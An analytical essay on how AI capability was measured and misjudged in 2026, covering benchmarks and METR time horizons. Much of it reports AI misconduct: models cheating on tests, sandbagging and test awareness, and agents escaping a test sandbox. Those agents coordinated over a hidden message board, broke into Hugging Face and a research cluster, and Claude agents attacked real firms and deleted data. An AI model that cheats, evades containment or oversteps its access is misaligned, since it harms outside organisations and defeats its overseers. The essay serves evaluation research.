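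Two studies from 2026 measured output instead of opinions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to a program) did double per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes weren't simply broken, but weaker evidence that they were worth making, because developers who have to double a count can split one change into two or make trivial repairs. A constant share of twice as many changes also means twice as many reversals to deal with.

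Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Amdahl's law would predict this result if coding were about 36% of the work of producing a release and the rest went no faster than before. Downloads did not rise as much as releases, so the effect on software use was smaller still.

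### Productivity, revenue and jobs

Even fewer of AI's effects are visible in statistics for a whole economy. Suppose AI cuts the time for a tenth of all work by a quarter. Total hours for the same output fall by 2.5%, and if the change takes five years, output per hour grows by about half a percentage point more each year. American productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent…* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. That rate rules out a sudden transformation of the economy but is consistent with a useful technology spreading at an ordinary speed.

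Growth in total output is an even less reliable sign of capability. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, partly because of investment in AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Building a data centre adds to output whether or not the models it runs are capable.

Noahpinion, an economics blog, describes two possible reasons why such capable models have changed the economy so slowly. The first is bottlenecks such as governance, in which case the economic figures understate what AI can do. The second is that intelligence itself brings diminishing returns, in which case even a far more intelligent system might change less than people expect. An assessor could compare industries that have many bottlenecks with industries that have few. If AI has spread quickly through software but slowly through medicine, where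 regulators have to approve its use, bottlenecks explain a good part of the delay.

Revenue responds faster than productivity and shows what customers think a system is worth. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026 so far. Combined growth can rise even when no company speeds up, because the faster-growing companies make up more of the total each year. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold, then 5.1-fold, then 6.6-fold.

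People worry most about AI's effect on employment, and the evidence for it is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure, which is consistent with a general slump.

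Companies' own explanations for layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American employers blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million total layoffs in the country in a typical month. Some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may prefer not to mention it. Hiring can also fall before AI is able to do the work. A manager who expects AI to do junior work in two years may stop recruiting juniors now, and the job figures will look the same whether or not the manager is right.

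## Why tests report too little or too much

Effects on research and jobs take months to appear, so early judgements of a new model rest mostly on test scores. A score depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. In November 2025 METR calculated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in several ways:

| What METR changed | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard method) | 2 h 42 min |
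| Used OpenAI's Codex software instead of its own, on a slightly different task set | Under 1 h |
| Removed seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counted cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Removed the faulty tasks and counted cheating as success | 5 h 15 min |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest. A score is too low when something stops the model from showing what it can do, and too high when the model gets credit for something other than the skill being tested.

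### Bigger budgets and more attempts

Elicitation is the work of prompting, equipping or further training a model so that a test shows what it can do. It takes time and money, so many testers allow the model only one attempt and a modest number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these limits lower scores.

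The team, mostly at AISI, tested three Anthropic and three OpenAI models on 398 tasks from five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts. The models could use far more tokens than usual and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When a model's working memory filled up, it wrote a summary of its earlier work and continued. In half of the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was right.

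| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

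The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two extra problems. The gain also varied widely between models. The two oldest models levelled off earlier on FrontierMath than most of the newer ones. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the ability of new models more than that of old ones, and make progress look slower than it is.

A tester can plot the score against the tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the end, the token budget was too small. On a set of hacking puzzles, all ten models with results were still improving at 50 million tokens. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per task and saw only modest gains after the first 5 million, so a bigger budget would probably not have changed its result much.

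Generous testing can also push a score too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget added 15.5 points when models got feedback on whether they were right, but 8.3 points when they didn't. Nobody can give a model that feedback on a question that hasn't been answered yet. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

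### Missing tools and unsuitable software

Without the right tools, a model can fail at work it is able to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a 2024 experiment in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised a score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of software repairs with light elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation.

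A model doesn't always score best with its developer's own software. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse on METR's tasks when it used OpenAI's Codex. METR suspects that Codex suits a different kind of work. But GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with its provider's set-up.

Better software often uses more compute, which makes the cause of an improvement hard to identify. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to stop and report its difficulties before continuing. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the set-ups with higher average scores also cost more. The extra reasoning may have raised the scores, but an agent that gets further in a game also uses more tokens because it makes more moves.

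Software also affects comparisons between models. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends testing every model with the same or equivalent planning software. If each model gets software tuned for it, the test compares whole systems. A buyer may well prefer that, but the winner's lead could come from the software.

Testers also have to decide when to stop looking for an ability. The Google DeepMind paper suggests matching the effort of a motivated attacker, but notes that some further improvement is always possible, so there is no clear end point. In *Intelligence Testing*, a GPT-4-era interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Schiefer, Bowman said he was "not very" sure that an ability was missing if their team had looked hard and not found it.

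If a test may have missed an ability the model has, one remedy is to train the model further on examples of the task. A handful of examples may be too few to bring the ability out, but with hundreds of thousands, the model may only reproduce them. Success after a little training is therefore better evidence that the model already had the skill than success after a lot.

### Testing old models

Studies can also underrate AI by testing models that are already behind. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. The typical paper tested models 10.45 points below the best then available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This lag was growing by about 4 points a year.

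Only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave the date of testing, so the researchers had to estimate most dates. Among 746 papers that did give it, the typical gap was 3.52 points. That figure is more reliable, but researchers who record the date may also be more careful to use recent models. Either way, when a paper reports that AI cannot do a task, it has often shown only that an older model couldn't.

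### Refusals and faulty tasks

When a model refuses questions on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score can reflect its willingness to answer rather than what it knows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% on a 60-question test of biology laboratory work, or 83.8% if every refusal and partial answer counted as correct. The expert baseline was 80%, so the model was either well below the experts or above them, depending on how those responses were counted.

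The difference between the two scores means that the model withheld a full answer on about 18.8% of the questions. It got 65 of the remaining 81.2 points, or 80%. If it knew the withheld answers equally well, it matched the experts. Testers can avoid this guesswork by using a version of the model without the refusals. OpenAI gave such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to METR and to SecureBio, a biological safety group.

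A faulty task lowers the score of every model that takes it. METR found seven such tasks by reading failed attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some required tools the agent didn't have, and others had ambiguous instructions. Removing them raised that model's time horizon by about 28%, but it raised GPT-5's by the same share, so the comparison between the two hardly changed. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it looks only at failures, so it would miss a task that a model can pass without doing the work.

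The model under test can be faulty as well. Eight days into METR's evaluation, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing, and METR collected new results.

### Sandbagging and test awareness

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might do it if training had taught it that a high score leads to restrictions, or if its instructions gave it another reason to fail. The most direct check is to give the model such a reason and see whether its accuracy drops. According to OpenAI, accuracy did not drop when the safety group Apollo Research tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol.

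Sandbagging could also show up as a score far below what the model's training compute and its other test results would predict. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed that check, since its results fitted METR's trend and OpenAI's expectations. METR still said it had no great way to rule out sandbagging. It relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had suppressed the relevant abilities, and it could not verify that assurance.

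A model can also recognise a test without meaning to fail it. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, the model mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. In one assessment, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misreads a test in this way might hold back an answer because it believes the tester wants caution. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a model may mention tests less because it notices fewer of them or because it keeps quiet about them. For similar reasons, finding no sign of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning cannot rule it out.

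Realistic tests help predict how a model will behave after release. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations and has a new model write the final reply, so the test uses the kind of request the model will get after release. When OpenAI tried this with GPT-5.5, the predicted rates of unwanted replies typically differed from the actual rates by a factor of 1.2. But this method measures what a model tends to do, and few ordinary conversations require the most it can do, so measuring capability still takes hard tests.

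A model that recognises a test can score low on purpose, for example by pretending not to know how to repair a program. Pretending won't help it score high, so a high score is good evidence of ability, provided that the model did the work.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270?

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks in June 2026 and could not be sure that the model had done the work. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

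The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The same attempts can give very different results depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that takes an expert 16 hours. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 40% if the tester excludes those attempts, and 70% if the tester counts them as successes. On METR's curve with k = 0.6, the value that fitted Claude Opus 4.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 1.6, 8 and 66 hours. The curve is so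 flat that a moderate change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is satisfactory. Counting it as a failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

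The standard figure is the most useful of the three for a customer, who needs finished work. If METR caught all the cheating, that figure is also a cautious estimate of what the model could do honestly. But for someone worried about cyberattacks, the cheating is evidence of skill, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test is a little like doing the same in a company's network.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

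The conclusion was reasonable, but it depended on weaker evidence than a normal METR result. A past trend can't show whether a new model departs from it, and the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

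Tests by AISI support METR's view. They show a clear improvement, but one far smaller than a jump from hours to weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It did not finish a second network of similar difficulty.

AISI also saw the new model cheat, in 12% of samples from its cyber tests, but GPT-5.5 had cheated more often, in 15%. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often the model cheats, so clearer rules may prevent some of the cheating. OpenAI attributes the cheating partly to training that made the model more persistent.

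When an AI agent tries to cheat on a test, testers can publish enough detail for readers to recalculate the results using their own definition of cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts behavior as attempted cheating only if the agent's commands show that it was trying to cheat. AI reviewers read every attempt, and people checked each case that counted. The released data list the cheating attempts with their scores, along with eleven borderline cases that the researchers did not count.

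### Tuning to the test

A developer can honestly raise a model's score by training it on tasks that resemble the benchmark, but may learn little about the model's ability from the result. METR expects that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was trained directly on tasks much like those in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs. Such training can teach a real skill, but if a model gains ten points on a famous benchmark and none on a new one of the same kind, the training probably didn't carry over. Contamination produces a similar pattern, and fresh private questions help with both problems.

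A model can also pick up habits that a scoring rule happens to reward. HealthBench awards points for each useful thing in a medical answer, so long answers have more chances to score. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The adjustment reverses the order of two of its models:

| Model | Average answer | Original score | Adjusted score |
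|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 characters | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 characters | 55.6 | 57.0 |

A patient may prefer the shorter answer, but the size of the penalty is a judgement, and here it favours the model OpenAI was launching. OpenAI publishes both scores, so readers can see how much the penalty changes the result.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

A benchmark called "reasoning" might mostly test vocabulary or the ability to follow a required format. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks had dealt with it.

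They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down by keyword, with an AI screen and by hand. Then 29 experts examined the remaining 445 benchmarks. Almost all had a weakness in at least one area:

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
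| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. About one benchmark in eight consisted only of material that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle harder numbers.

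The lack of statistics matters when scores are close. If one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 84, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the second model may be no better than the first.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the newest tests or those of groups such as METR. The experts also had to use judgement, and two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately well. The exact percentages could shift, but the experts' disagreement can't explain such a large shortage of statistical tests.

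*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two ways to check a benchmark against others. Scores on different mathematics tests should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a "mathematics" score tracks reading scores as closely as it tracks other mathematics scores, it may reflect general ability or skill at reading the questions. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots for time horizons to help readers judge what the horizons measure.

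The most direct check is to look at the work itself. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI agent whose code on a small set of real tasks often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. The tests measured whether the code ran correctly, while the reviewers wanted code that a project could use. That agent is now old, but Hong's November results on Epoch's own work show that the gap between test scores and usable work remains.

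### Which people set the human level?

A claim that a model is "better than experts" can rest on how a dozen people performed on one afternoon. OpenAI's comparison group for one laboratory test was 12 scientists with doctorates, and the expert mark was their 80th percentile, 36.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. In a group of 12, the third- or fourth-best score largely determines the 80th percentile, so one or two people doing unusually well or badly can change how the model compares. If the 12 were a random sample of such scientists, a 90% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile would run from the sixth-best score in the group to the best.

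On another test, of 350 virology questions, 36 experts averaged only 22.1%. To get credit for a question, they had to pick every true statement and no false one. A low human average may mean that the questions are very hard, that few of them fall within each expert's speciality, or that the experts didn't try hard. Paying for correct answers and recording the time spent would help to tell these explanations apart.

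Time horizons also depend on the human comparison group, and METR averages only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

If the human times were consistently wrong by as much as people usually differ, a model's horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours could then be anywhere from 5 to 26 hours, before accounting for any dispute about cheating. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the human times affect the estimate of a model's level much more than the estimate of the speed of progress. An exception would be if METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

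### Who chose the test?

If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance. A company that publishes only the ten its model won can make that model look consistently better. Unlike developers' overestimates of their own productivity, this selective reporting can mislead even when every score is accurate.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to change their tests. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced parts of its suite for AI research skills because one old test was close to saturation and another included problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. But a new suite makes it harder to compare a model with earlier ones. OpenAI also sets many of the thresholds for what counts as a worrying score. On a test of predicting how virus shells package DNA, the threshold was 0.600 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. OpenAI took advice from experts inside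 and outside the company, but a different panel might have chosen 0.5, which the model would have exceeded.

Outside testers reduce this problem but don't remove it. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. It relied mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly, and on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. The judgement may well be right, but it would be much more secure if a second team reached the same result with tasks it chose itself.

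### A checklist for reading a published score

The right-hand column gives the likely error if the answer is no or the source doesn't say.

| Question | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Was the model among the best available on the date of the test? | Too low, as a guide to what AI could do |
| Did the testers try more than one prompt and set of tools? | Too low |
| Had the score stopped rising before the budget ran out? | Too low |
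| Did they deal with refusals, for example by testing a version without them? | Too low |
| Did they check for signs of sandbagging? | Too low |
| Did they look for faults in the tasks that models passed as well as those they failed? | Either |
| Did the model have to choose its final answer without being told which ones were right? | Too high |
| Did they look for cheating and show how it affects the score? | Too high |
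| Do the results hold up on new tests of the same ability and on real work? | Too high |
| Was the human group large, qualified and motivated? | Usually too high, as a claim to beat people |
| Is the difference between models larger than the margin of error? | Either |
| Did someone independent choose the tests and publish all the results? | Too high |

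## What happened when capability was misjudged

A misleading test result does harm when somebody acts on it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both tested models' hacking skills on the assumption that the models could not reach the outside world, and the models broke into real companies. Other decisions may have made the opposite mistake, treating a system as more dangerous or capable than it was. These mistakes look more obvious in hindsight, so each decision has to be judged by what people knew, or could easily have checked, at the time.

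### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards in customers' versions because they would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure, and relied on isolation instead. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents could install software packages through one internal service but had no other route to the internet. OpenAI intended them to work separately.

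The agents found unknown flaws in that service. They used it to reach the internet and to leave one another messages, and some of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

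| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving messages and reached the internet | One internal team noticed both late in the month |
| 4–5 July | Caused an outage of the shared service | Opened a security incident, whose leaders did not know about the message board |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new board | Had rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
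| 10–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Received no alert |
| 16 July | Were attacking OpenAI's own network | Had not yet linked its tests to the attack, which Hugging Face made public that day |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, found the agents and made the link |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. OpenAI locked away the model that had done most of the attacking and paused one kind of training on its latest models. At the end of August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. None of the agents' efforts raised their scores. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

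OpenAI could hardly have known about the particular flaws, which were also new to the software's maker. Its reliance on that barrier is harder to defend, because the test was meant to find out how well the models could break through software defences, and the isolation worked only if they couldn't break through this one. When testers don't yet know how strong a model is, they need containment that would hold even if the model turned out to be stronger than they expected.

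OpenAI also used monitors that read models' written reasoning on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI has had the incident to learn from.

The weakest decision was to restart the tests after the outage. Someone at OpenAI had seen both the messages and the internet access six weeks earlier, but the people in charge of the response had not heard about the messages. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

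No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Including them was another risk that looked harmless, because a model given an impossible task should simply fail. But the agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

California sued OpenAI in November, claiming that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from risky practices (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it does little to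 show that the attack was unforeseeable. If the other laboratories had identified the problem before July, OpenAI's reply even helps the state's case.

### Safeguards in the wrong place

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July and reported that its cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The company had designed these safeguards to stop customers from misusing the model, and it left them off in the test because it expected the test environment to contain the model.

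Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when Hugging Face tried to defend itself against an attack, limits on leading American models kept it from using them, so it turned to Chinese models. The US government had demanded the limits because of what attackers might do with a capable model, but they made no exception for a company under attack. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access for security work, though the access would have been more useful a week earlier.

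### Did OpenAI misjudge the models too?

According to the launch document for GPT-5.6, the models in testing could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without help. Two days after the document came out, agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. An internal research model similar in size to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the attacking. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying some private test data to a public page.

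The statement may well have been accurate for the tests it was based on. GPT-5.6 Sol had found flaws in two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete attack. OpenAI had also cautioned that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". In July, hundreds of agents shared discoveries and continued one another's unfinished work. A test of one agent alone was a poor predictor of what so many could do together, and OpenAI had no reason to test them together while it believed they could not communicate.

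Whether the models had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" line is still disputed. The company's policy was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes several experts who thought a plain reading put the models over the line. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, conceded that the wording is open to argument. The definition requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind.

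Johnson's group had also challenged OpenAI in February over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its rules required the extra protections only for models that could also work alone for long periods, which the model had not shown it could do. By July, OpenAI's agents were working for days. The judgement was defensible for GPT-5.3-Codex but was out of date within five months, and OpenAI needed to make it again for each new model.

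In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a later model that had no part in the attack. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the policy. A rewrite was overdue, because a threshold is of little use as a warning if experts can't apply it to a real break-in.

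### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed. OpenAI reports that a similar mistake at Irregular gave OpenAI's models access to the internet.

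In one test that was meant to have only fictional targets, a fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude attacked the real company, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. Anthropic admits that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". In another case, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything.

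Occasional spot checks would probably have missed all this. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. But anyone could have checked in minutes whether the test machines could open a public website. The evidence had also been available for a long time. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic's September review, added a fourth incident that dated from January.

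These were only partly misjudgements of capability. Claude got in by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, which Anthropic knew it could do. Anthropic was wrong about the test environment, and then about the model's behaviour. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude kept describing the real internet as part of the simulation in its written reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

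In its July report, Anthropic had also taken some comfort from the newest of the three models, which stopped once it recognised a real target. When Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model kept attacking most of the time. It may have stopped by chance the first time, and a single run could not show a tendency. It was reasonable for Anthropic to publish quickly so that others could learn of the incidents, but it could have reported what the models did and left the explanation for later.

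### A forecast that was too low, then perhaps too high

Forecasters misjudge capability when they rely on a trend that has already changed. In January 2026, METR researcher Cotra predicted the length of software tasks that the best AI agents would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt "much too conservative".

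Cotra's forecast stayed close to the long-run trend. Over the 13 months from the record-holder's release to the end of 2026, five hours would grow to about 20 at the average pace since 2019, or to about 60 at the pace since 2024 on METR's original tasks. Cotra knew that progress might have sped up, but added only a few hours to account for it.

Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. In November METR put the best public model at about 40 hours, which is at the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well below the revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but the revised guess may turn out to be less accurate than the original forecast. The 12-hour figure alone was too uncertain to justify so large a change, but Cotra also had other evidence, including agents that had written a web browser, which would take a person many weeks.

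The forecast itself did little harm, because Cotra gave a range and promptly published the correction. But a company that had timed its safeguards to the forecast would have put them in place some months late.

Older predictions failed in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes people who dismissed worries about AI by arguing that nobody could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of compute. Companies later got it by ordinary means. Such examples are easy to find, but they leave out the predicted breakthroughs that never happened.

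### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company withheld the full model because it feared misuse, but let selected news outlets try a demonstration. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that many academics thought the danger overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

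People who worked on the release still disagree with the company about whether its caution was a mistake. In 2025 OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and traced it to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in a single leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, was closely involved at the time and denied that this belief played any part. He argued that a gradual release with lessons at each step was right, and said that many security experts had thanked the company for it.

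OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model seems defensible given what the company knew in 2019. Nobody had experience with a public model that wrote so well, and although researchers lost some time during the nine-month wait, OpenAI could have ended it at any point. If the chance of serious misuse was one in ten, nothing would happen nine times out of ten, so the quiet outcome doesn't prove that the fear was unreasonable. The publicity is harder to defend, because OpenAI demonstrated the model to journalists when most researchers could not examine it, which made it easier to accuse the company of hype.

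Some people made the same charge when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, dismissing the story as marketing. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, called this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and law enforcement had become involved. The timing also makes marketing an unlikely explanation, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

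### Who found the enzyme system?

A claim can also overstate how much of a result came from the AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people had guided the search.

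Anthropic said in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them. If so, two groups may have found the same thing independently, which happens often in science when both search the same public data. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing the instructions its staff gave the agents and the order of the agents' findings.

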